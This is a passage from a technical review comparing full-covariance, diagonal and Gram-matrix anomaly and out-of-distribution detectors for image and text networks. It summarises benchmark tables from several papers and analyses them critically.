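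The comparison is very close to ideal, but the two scores estimate their statistics slightly differently. The full-covariance score uses shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix so that it can be inverted even when there are few images. The variances-only score uses the raw standard deviations. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points.

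Rippel and colleagues also split the features into principal components, as Kamoi and Kobayashi did. At level 7, the results were:

| Components kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 96.7% |
| Those with the most variance, 99% in total | 93.4% |
| Those with the most variance, 95% in total | 87.1% |
| Those with the least variance, 1% in total | 96.1% |
| Those with the least variance, 0.1% in total | 94.5% |
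| Those with the least variance, 0.01% in total | 89.6% |

The last row uses an average of about 16 components, which together account for a ten-thousandth of the variance. They still detect defects better than the variances-only score does with all 272 features (89.6% against 85.1%). Since that score scales each feature separately and misses so much, the useful directions here must be largely mixtures of features.

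The low-variance directions also make it hard to set a threshold from theory. Rippel and colleagues used the Gaussian formula to set a threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.3% with a smaller network, after adding altered copies of the training images to the training set. The actual rate was 5.8% with the high-variance components, 13.5% with all of them and 18.9% with the low-variance ones. Without the altered copies, it was 99.8% with all components. A small variance is easy to underestimate from a few images, and dividing by an underestimate makes ordinary inputs look extreme.

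Per-neuron scores have a related weakness. The variances-only score divides by each feature's variance, so it often failed altogether on ResNet features taken after a ReLU, where some features were zero on every normal image and therefore had zero variance. A developer can avoid this by adding a small constant to each variance.

### Defects at each position in an image

Two studies from 2026 make the same comparison with PaDiM, a detector that fits a separate Gaussian at every position in an image. In *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge*, Stropeni, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) replaced each covariance matrix with its diagonal to adapt PaDiM to small factory devices. The full and diagonal versions use the same 224 features from MobileNetV2, a compact image network. VisA is a second collection of product photographs.

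| Task | Dataset | AUROC, full covariance | AUROC, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defective images | MVTec AD | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Finding defective images | VisA | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Finding defective pixels | MVTec AD | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Finding defective pixels | VisA | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Stropeni and colleagues read the pixel results generously when they conclude that the diagonal keeps the information needed to locate a defect. The drop in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.94 means that the share of cases in which a normal pixel outscores a defective one doubles from 3% to 6%.

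Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, tested detectors that learn the 15 MVTec categories one after another. One version of PaDiM stores a separate Gaussian for each category, and another merges them into a single Gaussian at each position. They report the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate and is 1 for a perfect detector. For defective pixels, the scores were:

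| Network | Separate, full | Separate, diagonal | Merged, full | Merged, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| PhiNet | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The full covariance is better in every pair, and its lead is about twice as large after merging, probably because merging creates new correlations. Two features that are both high for cables and both low for capsules will be correlated in the merged data even if they are independent within each category. Separate Gaussians already capture this dependence, much as clusters did for the per-neuron monitor on CIFAR-10.

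The differences in F1 for whole images are smaller, between 0.02 and 0.05, but even a poor detector can have a high image F1 here. Barusco and colleagues found that an earlier version of the merged detector had an image F1 of 0.80 but an AUROC of only 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Ibarra and Peeples (2025), in *Patch distribution modeling framework adaptive cosine estimator (PaDiM-ACE) for anomaly detection*, looked for ships in radar images of the sea. With a full covariance matrix, the AUROC for whole images was 73.8%. Using only the diagonal, which scales each feature separately, gave 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Using a single average variance for all features gave 81.3%, better than the full matrix.

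Their score, however, measures the angle between an input's deviation from normal and the average feature vector of known anomalies, rather than a Mahalanobis distance. The detector therefore needs examples of the anomalies it is meant to detect. The covariance matrix only sets the coordinates in which the detector measures that angle. Ordinary PaDiM, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, reached 87.2% on the same dataset in a separate comparison.

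### A diagonal that already uses correlation

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* appears to contain the strongest evidence against using a full covariance matrix. It tests the full and diagonal models mentioned earlier, which fit one matrix per class, and a "tied" model, in which all classes share one full matrix. The table gives AUROCs on OpenOOD, where near-OOD images resemble the training data more than far-OOD images do.

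| Training data | OOD images | Full, per class | Diagonal, per class | Full, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.63% | 89.14% | 89.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 93.50% | 90.86% | 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 79.22% | 79.22% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 81.20% | 82.88% | 82.98% |
| ImageNet | Near | 70.66% | 80.60% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet | Far | 86.31% | 90.85% | 92.70% |

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the diagonal model beats the full per-class model by almost ten points on near-OOD images. But each of its dimensions is a mixture of neurons rather than a single neuron, because the researchers rescaled and rotated the activations before fitting any of the models, so that the average covariance within a class became diagonal. The diagonal model therefore already accounts for the correlations that the classes share on average, and leaves out only how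 each class's correlations differ from that average.

The experiment therefore tests whether each class needs its own correlations. These helped a little on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On ImageNet, the full model needs a matrix with 295,296 distinct entries for each class, and it overfitted. It stopped improving at 128 dimensions, while the diagonal models continued to do considerably better, especially on near-OOD images. This is a good argument for sharing a covariance matrix between classes, as Lee and colleagues did, but it doesn't show that a per-neuron monitor would do as well.

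The comparisons that do use unrotated features all concern defects or radar targets, with networks trained to classify other kinds of images. A search found no equivalent test for a classifier monitored on its own task, with SVHN or similar images as the OOD inputs. The 2024 CIFAR-10 study by Hashemi and colleagues comes close, but its per-neuron monitor counted votes instead of summing squared deviations.

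The search also found no comparison of a full covariance with its own diagonal on adversarial inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested their partial distance on four kinds of attack, using both of Lee and colleagues' refinements. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the first nine components changed the marginal distance's AUROC by at most half a point on each attack. Low-variance directions seem to be enough to detect these attacks too, but without a score that uses only each neuron's variance, we can't tell whether checking each neuron separately would have detected them.

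## Why covariance scores work on some networks and fail on others

The Mahalanobis distance describes every class with the same Gaussian shape, which fits some networks better than others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two transformers that classify ImageNet photographs, ViT-B and SwinV2-B. It tests both on NINCO, a collection of photographs whose makers checked by hand that it contains none of ImageNet's classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 31.3% of the NINCO images on ViT-B and 58.2% on SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier (87.1% compared with 84.5%).

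### Activation vectors that vary too much in length

Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the activation vectors (the square root of the sum of squared activations). In a large layer with Gaussian activations, this length hardly varies within a class because it combines many separate contributions. With 1,024 independent neurons of mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length is 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. When they drew artificial vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, the lengths stayed close to a typical value for each class. The real lengths varied far more, within classes and between them.

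Such variation is a problem for a shared covariance matrix. Suppose one class has vectors of length 10 with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and another has vectors of length 20 with a standard deviation of 2. If the classes are equally common, the pooled variance is 2.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.6. An input three of its own class's standard deviations from the class mean is then 1.9 pooled standard deviations away in the first class and 3.8 in the second. As a result, the monitor flags too few inputs in the first class and too many in the second.

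Müller and Hein measured this mismatch as how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared ones, averaged over all directions. The average deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for ViT-B.

On SwinV2-B, the anomaly score also rises with vector length, whether an image is ID or OOD. Many OOD images produce short vectors and so look normal, including images that should be easy to catch, such as plain black ones, which activate the network only weakly. On this network, the Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of 17 tests with synthetic images of this kind, accepting at least 10% of the images in each failed test.

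Weak activation may also explain why the per-neuron monitor did worse than random alarms on CIFAR-10. Modelling the covariances made detection work on that network, but it isn't enough on SwinV2-B.

### Normalising every vector to length one

Mahalanobis++ divides each activation vector by its length, in training and in operation, and then computes the class means, the shared covariance and the distance as before. In the two-class example, both classes now have a standard deviation of 0.1. On SwinV2-B, the mismatch between class variances falls from 0.26 to 0.12, and the monitor passes all 17 tests with synthetic images. Its FPR95 on NINCO drops from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as ViT-B without normalisation.

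Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet networks, using five sets of OOD images. The average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, but the gains were very uneven.

| Network | FPR95, original vectors | FPR95, normalised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| SwinV2-L | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| EVA02-L | 19.7% | 17.7% |
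| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L | 21.0% | 23.9% |

Of the 44 networks, only those in the last three rows got worse. The two ViTs share a training recipe that already produces vectors whose lengths need no correction, so normalising them only discards whatever information the length contained. At the other extreme, the covariance matrix of the contrastively trained ResNet-50 helped only once the vectors had equal lengths. Before that, the network's FPR95 was 95.5%, which is no better than guessing.

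### What the covariances add after normalisation

A per-neuron monitor could also normalise its activations, so these gains are not evidence that modelling covariances helps. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) provides a more relevant comparison, averaged over three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B) and the same five OOD sets. The two simpler distances in the table presumably also use normalised vectors.

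| Distance to the nearest class mean | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, original vectors | 80.24% | 62.86% |
| Sum of absolute differences | 86.67% | 52.42% |
| Euclidean | 87.39% | 49.27% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised vectors | 87.75% | 47.42% |

Normalisation raises the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by 7.5 points. The Mahalanobis distance beats the Euclidean distance by only 0.4 points, although it does better on all five OOD sets. This difference combines the effects of variances and covariances, and one of those effects could be negative.

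Kim and Yoon got a larger improvement by adding a term to the score: the variance of an image's distances to the 1,000 class means. An ID image usually lies close to one class mean and far from the others, so this variance is high. The term raises the AUROC to 88.02% for the Euclidean distance and 88.64% for the Mahalanobis distance. With it, the Euclidean score, which ignores covariance, beats Mahalanobis++, though Kim and Yoon needed some OOD images to choose the term's weight.

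The covariances matter much more for networks that were never trained on the monitored classes. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, tested three CLIP-type image encoders, which learn to match images with captions. They left the encoders unchanged and used labelled images from each dataset to compute class means and a shared covariance matrix. One of the datasets, MIDOG, contains microscope images of breast cancer. The AUROCs below are averages over the three encoders and over near-OOD and far-OOD images, calculated from their results.

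| ID dataset | Euclidean | Mahalanobis, all directions | Mahalanobis, high-variance directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.2% | 75.7% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| MIDOG | 73.8% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

Here the full covariance matrix adds 11 to 19 points. One likely reason is that training a classifier pulls each class into a compact cluster, which leaves less correlation to model. A general-purpose encoder also represents many things unrelated to the classes, and these vary together. The large gains that Rippel and colleagues found for factory defects also came from a network trained on other images. But the formulas in ReMaD use the original vectors, while Kim and Yoon normalised theirs, so training may not explain the whole difference.

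### Directions that add only noise

The last column of the table comes from a reduced-rank Mahalanobis distance, which drops the directions with the least variance. Bolluyt and Comaniciu keep enough principal components to cover 99% of the variance within classes, or 95% if many components have a sizeable variance. The reduced version beat both other distances in 22 of 24 comparisons, with its largest gains on ImageNet.

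This can be consistent with the earlier finding that low-variance directions contain most of the signal, because a direction helps only if OOD inputs deviate along it more than ID inputs do, relative to the ID variance. Otherwise it adds noise. Suppose a layer has 768 directions and OOD inputs raise the squared distance by 60, entirely along 100 of them. For Gaussian activations, the squared distance over those 100 directions has a standard deviation of 14 on ID inputs, so the increase is more than four standard deviations. Over all 768 directions, the standard deviation is 39, so the same increase is only 1.5 standard deviations.

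The informative directions differ between networks. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score on ImageNet transformers with only the first or only the last principal components. Some networks needed just a few high-variance components to detect nearly as well as they could, while others needed most of the components. A ViT trained on a larger version of ImageNet did best with mainly low-variance components, so dropping those would probably hurt detection, as it did in the factory-defect experiment.

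Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, change the covariance matrix for every new input. They take the part of the input's activation vector that lies in the low-variance directions, call it a, and subtract aaᵀ from the matrix Σ before inverting it. If r is the input's deviation from a class mean and d² its original squared distance, a standard identity for matrix inverses gives the new squared distance:

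d² − (rᵀΣ⁻¹a)² / (p − 1), where p = aᵀΣ⁻¹a

Guo and colleagues intend the subtraction to make the distance more sensitive along a, which it does if p is below 1. But they report that p is far above 1 on an ImageNet network. At such values, the adjustment lowers the distance and removes nearly all of the deviation along a. In practice, their method seems to discount low-variance directions, much as the reduced-rank distance does.

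Their ablation separates the effect of this adjustment from that of the covariance matrix used. An overall covariance matrix includes differences between classes, while a within-class matrix, like the one Lee and colleagues used, excludes them. All versions use normalised vectors, and the results are given as FPR95.

| Adjustment | Covariance matrix | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | ImageNet, ViT | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
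|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Overall | 35.84% | 33.16% | 60.43% |
| All directions | Overall | 36.61% | 32.31% | 61.77% |
| Low-variance directions | Overall | 53.70% | 86.32% | 52.17% |
| All directions | Within-class | 30.16% | 27.05% | 60.49% |
| Low-variance directions | Within-class | 29.98% | 26.94% | 51.77% |

On DenseNet and ViT, nearly all of the improvement comes from using the within-class covariance matrix. On ResNet-50, that matrix makes little difference, and the improvement comes from restricting the adjustment to low-variance directions. On ViT, the same restriction ruins detection if the adjustment uses the overall matrix.

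The table has no row for a within-class matrix without any adjustment, which would be Mahalanobis++, so the adjustment's effect can't be isolated. It may contribute almost nothing on ViT, where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 27.11% in a separate comparison, practically the same as the full method.

### Subtracting a class-free distance

The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, discounts directions differently. It takes the squared distance to each class and subtracts the squared marginal distance, which uses a single Gaussian for all classes. The anomaly score is the smallest of these differences.

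If all classes have the same mean in some direction, the within-class variance in that direction equals the overall variance. An input ten standard deviations from the mean in that direction then adds 100 to both distances, which leaves their difference unchanged. Only directions that separate the classes can contribute to the difference. When the difference is read as a likelihood ratio, the class-free Gaussian substitutes for the unknown OOD density.

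Subtracting the class-free distance should help with near-OOD images, which resemble the training data in most ways but belong to none of its classes. Averaged over Müller and Hein's 44 networks, it lowered the FPR95 by about 4.6 points on NINCO, a near-OOD set, but by only 0.7 points over all five sets. On three ordinary ResNets, it raised the five-set average by 7 to 13 points. Such an increase is likely when OOD images stand out in directions that the classes share, as the house numbers did in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment.

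The relative distance also loses its advantage once the vectors are normalised to equal length. Its average FPR95 was then 38.9%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. A long vector tends to increase both distances, so subtracting one from the other probably removes some of the effect of length. After normalisation, the subtraction has less of this effect to remove, and it still discards useful directions.

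Janiak and colleagues found the largest gains on networks pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. In some cases, these networks then detected OOD images as well as their fine-tuned counterparts. This fits the explanation that general-purpose features contain a lot of variation unrelated to the classes.

### Predicting success from ID data

Classification accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network suits the Mahalanobis distance. Janiak and colleagues studied transformers from several families, including BEiTv2, ViT, DeiT3, EVA02 and CLIP, with ImageNet as the ID data and the usual five OOD sets. They found that a network more than ten points more accurate than another did not necessarily detect OOD inputs better.

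They looked for properties of the ID activations that track detection performance, and two stood out. One is the local dimension, which uses the distances from an input to its 50 nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the activations vary in around that input. The other is the slope of the spectrum, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances along the principal components, sorted from largest to smallest. With a slope of −0.01 and 768 components, for instance, the largest variance is about 2,000 times the smallest.

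The product of the local dimension and the steepness of the slope correlates strongly with FPR95 across networks, and networks with lower products tend to detect OOD inputs better. To explain why the spectrum matters, Janiak and colleagues write the squared Mahalanobis distance as the squared Euclidean length of the deviation times a weighted average of 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance along component i. Each weight is the share of the squared deviation along that component. If the spectrum is steep, two ID inputs equally far from their class mean can have very different scores, because a deviation along a component with variance 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as an equally long one along a component with variance 1. ID scores may then spread out and overlap with OOD scores.

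Janiak and colleagues also make normalisation adjustable by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting it to 1 makes its length 1. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 16 and 4 end up with lengths 4 and 2, which reduces the difference between them. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative. A negative β exaggerates differences in length.

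They choose β without OOD images by computing the product for values of β from −2 to 2 and picking the value at the most pronounced turning point. The table shows FPR95 for selected networks and the average over all 12.

| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | β chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, further trained on a larger ImageNet | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| EVA02, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
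| Average of 12 networks | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

The rule avoids the harm that full normalisation does to ViT-L, but on average it beats full normalisation by only 0.7 points. Networks with a low product tend to detect better, yet within a network the rule usually picks the β that gives the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship across networks need not match the one within a network. The product may therefore be useful for screening networks, but it does not yet satisfactorily explain why some detect better than others.

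### Rankings change with the network and the shift

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares many kinds of score on convolutional networks and vision transformers. The ID data are CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The paper sorts the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's embedding space, and uses statistical tests to find groups of leading scores that are indistinguishable.

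On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for near-OOD images. Scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the images grew less similar to the training data. On fine-tuned transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a few principal components reconstruct an activation vector, or how much of the vector lies outside their span. These scores depend on correlations between neurons because the components come from a covariance matrix. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, they don't divide each direction by its variance.

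Simple scores computed from the output probabilities detected misclassified images best on both kinds of network. For catching errors, a better model of the activations may not improve on the network's confidence, even though that confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would suit a new network from eight measurements of how compactly its classes cluster and how regularly they are arranged. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional network, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The gap between the recommended scores and the best available one was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score used everywhere. This somewhat overstates the predictor's performance, because it recommends a shortlist and is judged by the best score on it. A developer without OOD data would still have to choose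 from that list.

### Averages hide unusual combinations in text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an activation vector for each. For text, the usual Mahalanobis monitor averages the vectors within each text and fits a single Gaussian to the averages from the training texts. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) use a small example to show how averaging can erase the difference between ID and OOD texts. Each ID text has two tokens, with vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the two in each OOD text are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so a monitor that uses only the averages cannot tell them apart.

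As in the two-neuron example, each neuron is near 1 or −1 in both kinds of text, and only the combination differs. With the noise in this example, a Gaussian fitted to single tokens would have a correlation of 0.99 and give the OOD tokens a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 200.

AP-OOD starts by writing the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions w₁ to wₙ:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz̄ − wⱼᵀμ)²

where z̄ is the average token vector of the text and μ is its mean over the training texts. The directions can be the principal components, each scaled by one over its standard deviation. AP-OOD then replaces the plain average by a different weighted average for each direction, in which tokens that point along wⱼ count more. It pools the training tokens in the same way to get the reference value for that direction. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how strongly the weights favour those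 tokens. If it is zero, all tokens count equally and the formula can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD learns the directions from ID texts, and can use examples of OOD texts if there are any.

Hofmann and colleagues tested it without such examples on a model that summarises BBC news articles and on one that translates English into French. The monitors used the token vectors of either the input or the generated output. The results are averages over four OOD datasets for summarisation and eight for translation.

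| Task and tokens | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, AP-OOD | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, input | 88.44% | 98.91% | 39.69% | 4.67% |
| Summarisation, output | 86.04% | 96.39% | 41.51% | 16.26% |
| Translation, input | 70.96% | 74.81% | 80.49% | 75.25% |
| Translation, output | 71.46% | 77.38% | 84.28% | 70.37% |

The Mahalanobis distance and AP-OOD differ most on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are news like the training data but come from other publishers. Using the input tokens, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% of these articles as in-distribution, while AP-OOD accepted 13%. The Mahalanobis distance already worked well on conversations and Reddit posts.

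In translation, both monitors miss most OOD texts. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model's own probabilities, had an FPR95 of 77.08%, better than the Mahalanobis distance on the output tokens, even though it uses no activations.

AP-OOD had the same number of parameters as the Mahalanobis distance in these tests, so its lead doesn't come from extra parameters. But it changes both the averaging and the choice of directions. Another detector, Deep SVDD, also learns from ID texts but uses plain averages. Its FPR95 on the summariser's input was 27.84%, about a third of the way from the Mahalanobis distance to AP-OOD, which suggests that the averaging matters more than the choice of directions. The comparison includes no per-neuron score, so it doesn't show how much the Mahalanobis distance gained from correlations.

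Hofmann and colleagues also applied AP-OOD to Pythia-160M, a text generator that is tiny by current standards, and left large language models to future work. One obstacle is deciding what counts as OOD for a model trained in several stages, with different data at each stage, on a vast and often secret collection of text. LoRA-BAM, the box monitor for fine-tuned language models, avoids this by treating only the fine-tuning questions as ID.

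## Gram matrices: single-channel terms against pair terms

Averaging can hide unusual combinations in images as well as in text. In a convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, each channel applies one learned filter at every position in the image and outputs a map of activations. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector averages each map into a single number, which discards where the channel was active. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), Sastry and Oore instead multiply the maps together before summing over positions. Their detector has separate terms for single channels and for pairs of channels, and they tested each kind alone.

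### Products within one image

Write a layer's activations as a table F, with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ

The entry Gᵢⱼ is the product of the activations of channels i and j, summed over all positions. A diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the sum of one channel's squared activations. An off-diagonal entry is large if two channels are strongly active in the same places.

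Sastry and Oore found that OOD images could pass as normal because many weak activations can add up to the same total as one strong activation. They therefore raise each activation to a power p, from 1 to 10, before multiplying, and take the p-th root of each entry afterwards. At p = 1, one activation of 4 and sixteen activations of 1 both give a diagonal entry of 16. At p = 10, the strong activation still gives 16, but the sixteen weak ones give about 1.3.

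For each class, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class. On a new image, only entries outside their range add to the score. Each adds its distance from the nearer end of the range, divided by the absolute value of that end. The monitor sums these deviations within each layer, divides each layer's sum by its average on held-out ID images, and adds the results.

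A covariance matrix describes how neurons vary together across many inputs, whereas each image has its own Gram matrix. The monitor checks each entry of the Gram matrix against its own interval, much as a box monitor checks each neuron. It captures dependence between channels only through the products in those entries, and ignores any dependence between entries.

### A two-channel example

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. In every training image, both channels are active at the first and third positions, with the same strength s, which varies between 1 and 3.

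| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | G₁₁ | G₂₂ | G₁₂ | Channel averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (s, 0, s, 0) | (s, 0, s, 0) | 2 to 18 | 2 to 18 | 2 to 18 | Equal, 0.5 to 1.5 |
| A | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| B | (3, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 18 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

In image A, the channels are active in different places, so the pair entry G₁₂ drops to 0, which adds (2 − 0)/2 = 1 to the score. The diagonal entries and the averages are ordinary, so a Mahalanobis distance computed on the averages would miss this image even with a perfect estimate of their covariance.

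In image B, the channels are active in the right places but with different strengths. All three entries are within their ranges, so the Gram monitor misses it, and higher powers don't help. The Mahalanobis distance would catch it easily, because the two averages are always equal in training. The two methods capture different kinds of dependence, so one outperforming the other doesn't show how much dependence matters in general.

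### Strong results on easy images

Sastry and Oore tested their method on two kinds of image network, ResNet and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. They compared its detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate with those of softmax confidence, ODIN, and the Mahalanobis detector with its refinements. Their method was best in 15 of 24 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, on par with the best in 6, and second in 3. Unlike ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, it needed no OOD examples for tuning. These results were strong for 2019, but the method scored lower in a later common benchmark.

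At least one of the leads Sastry and Oore report for their method is overstated. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, they list 97.6% for their method and 87.8% for the Mahalanobis detector. Lee and colleagues reported 96.4% for their own Mahalanobis detector, and Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (2019) give the same figure in *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* With that figure, the lead is about one point instead of ten.

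Most of the OOD images were also easy to detect. In 18 of the 24 combinations, they were larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and shrinking may leave traces that have little to do with what the image shows. A 2020 version of the paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, also tests the method on cropped photographs. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it detected 96.6% of shrunken LSUN scenes but only 64.8% of cropped ones.

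Sastry and Oore acknowledge that their method does poorly when OOD images resemble the training data. When CIFAR-100 images were the OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 network, it caught 32.9% of them on the ResNet and 26.7% on the DenseNet, while softmax confidence caught 33.3% and 40.3%. They suspect the problem is the way they score deviations. The similar look of the two datasets could also be to blame, since programs that imitate artistic styles use Gram matrices to represent texture. Sastry and Oore doubt this explanation because the higher-order matrices, which matter most for detection, can differ even when the ordinary ones are similar.

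The method can also be used on data other than photographs. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) applied Gram, Mahalanobis and energy-based detectors to networks that classify skin lesions, lung sounds and the movements of people with Parkinson's disease. They report detection accuracy above 95% in most cases.

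### Diagonal entries against off-diagonal entries

To find out where the detector's performance came from, Sastry and Oore ran it with only the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices, only the off-diagonal entries, and the full matrices. They scored each entry by either its range or its squared z-score, and combined the layers with or without rescaling them by their average deviation, for a total of 12 settings. The table shows the average detection rate at 5% false alarms over the 24 combinations, which exclude CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

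| Score for each entry | Layers rescaled? | Diagonal only | Off-diagonal only | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Squared z-score | Yes | 86.6% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Range | No | 87.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Squared z-score | No | 77.3% | 83.7% | 83.3% |

In the best setting, adding the pair terms to the diagonal gains 0.3 points. Changing how the diagonal alone is scored gains far more, with 8.8 points from replacing z-scores with ranges and 7.5 from rescaling the layers.

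The gain could be small because 95% leaves little room for improvement. To check this, the next table shows the six combinations without shrunken photographs, all with rescaled layers. The last row averages the figures above it.

| Training data and network | OOD images | Range, diagonal | Range, off-diagonal | Range, full | z-score, diagonal | z-score, off-diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
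| CIFAR-10, ResNet | SVHN | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 70.7% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | SVHN | 96.6% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SVHN | 83.1% | 79.1% | 81.4% | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | SVHN | 89.4% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 59.7% | 63.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 85.9% | 85.5% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| SVHN, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 93.5% | 94.3% |
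| Average | | 87.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |

When the monitor uses ranges, the full matrix beats the diagonal by less than a point on average, even though there is plenty of room for improvement. The pair terms help networks trained on house numbers detect CIFAR-10 images, but the diagonal does at least as well as the full matrix whenever the house numbers are the OOD images. Sastry and Oore recommend the full matrix because each kind of entry sometimes works where the other doesn't.

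With z-scores, the off-diagonal entries did better in 19 of 28 cases, this time including CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but by more than one point in only 11 of them. The largest gain was for the CIFAR-100 ResNet on shrunken photographs, where the detection rate on TinyImageNet was 68.0% with the diagonal entries and 84.2% with the off-diagonal ones. One possible reason is that individual entries don't follow a bell curve, as Sastry and Oore point out, while sums over many pairs may come closer to one. If so, part of the gain comes from a better fit to the scoring rule rather than from the dependence between channels.

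Pair terms didn't help with the hardest OOD images either. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the diagonal detected 33.3% of CIFAR-100 images and the off-diagonal entries detected 32.9%. The best of the 12 settings on this task, the diagonal with ranges and no rescaling, detected 42.5%.

The ablation doesn't completely separate single-channel information from pair information. If one channel becomes twice as active, all its products with other channels double, so the off-diagonal entries contain much of the information on the diagonal. Dividing Gᵢⱼ by √(GᵢᵢGⱼⱼ) would remove the strength of each channel and leave only how well the two maps overlap, but none of the 12 settings does this. The diagonal is also a richer baseline than one z-score per neuron, because it summarises every channel at ten different powers. At the highest power, it is close to the square of the channel's largest activation. The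 ablation therefore shows that a good summary of separate channels can achieve nearly all of the detection performance, but not that overlap contains no information.

### Replacing pairs with row sums

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct Gram entries at each power. To save time and memory, Sastry and Oore sum each row of the matrix and record ranges for the 512 sums instead. They report that this changes the results by less than 0.5%, usually imperceptibly. The off-diagonal and full-matrix results in the ablation also come from row sums, so the ablation doesn't test individual pairs. The code that the Vector Institute released under the paper's title sums each row before taking the p-th root.

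At p = 1, the sum of row i equals the product of channel i's map with the total of all the maps. This sum depends on whether channel i is active where the rest of the layer is active, but not on which other channels are active there. In the two-channel example, the row sums range from 4 to 36 in training. Both row sums for image A are 8, so a check on row sums misses the image, although the individual entry detected it.

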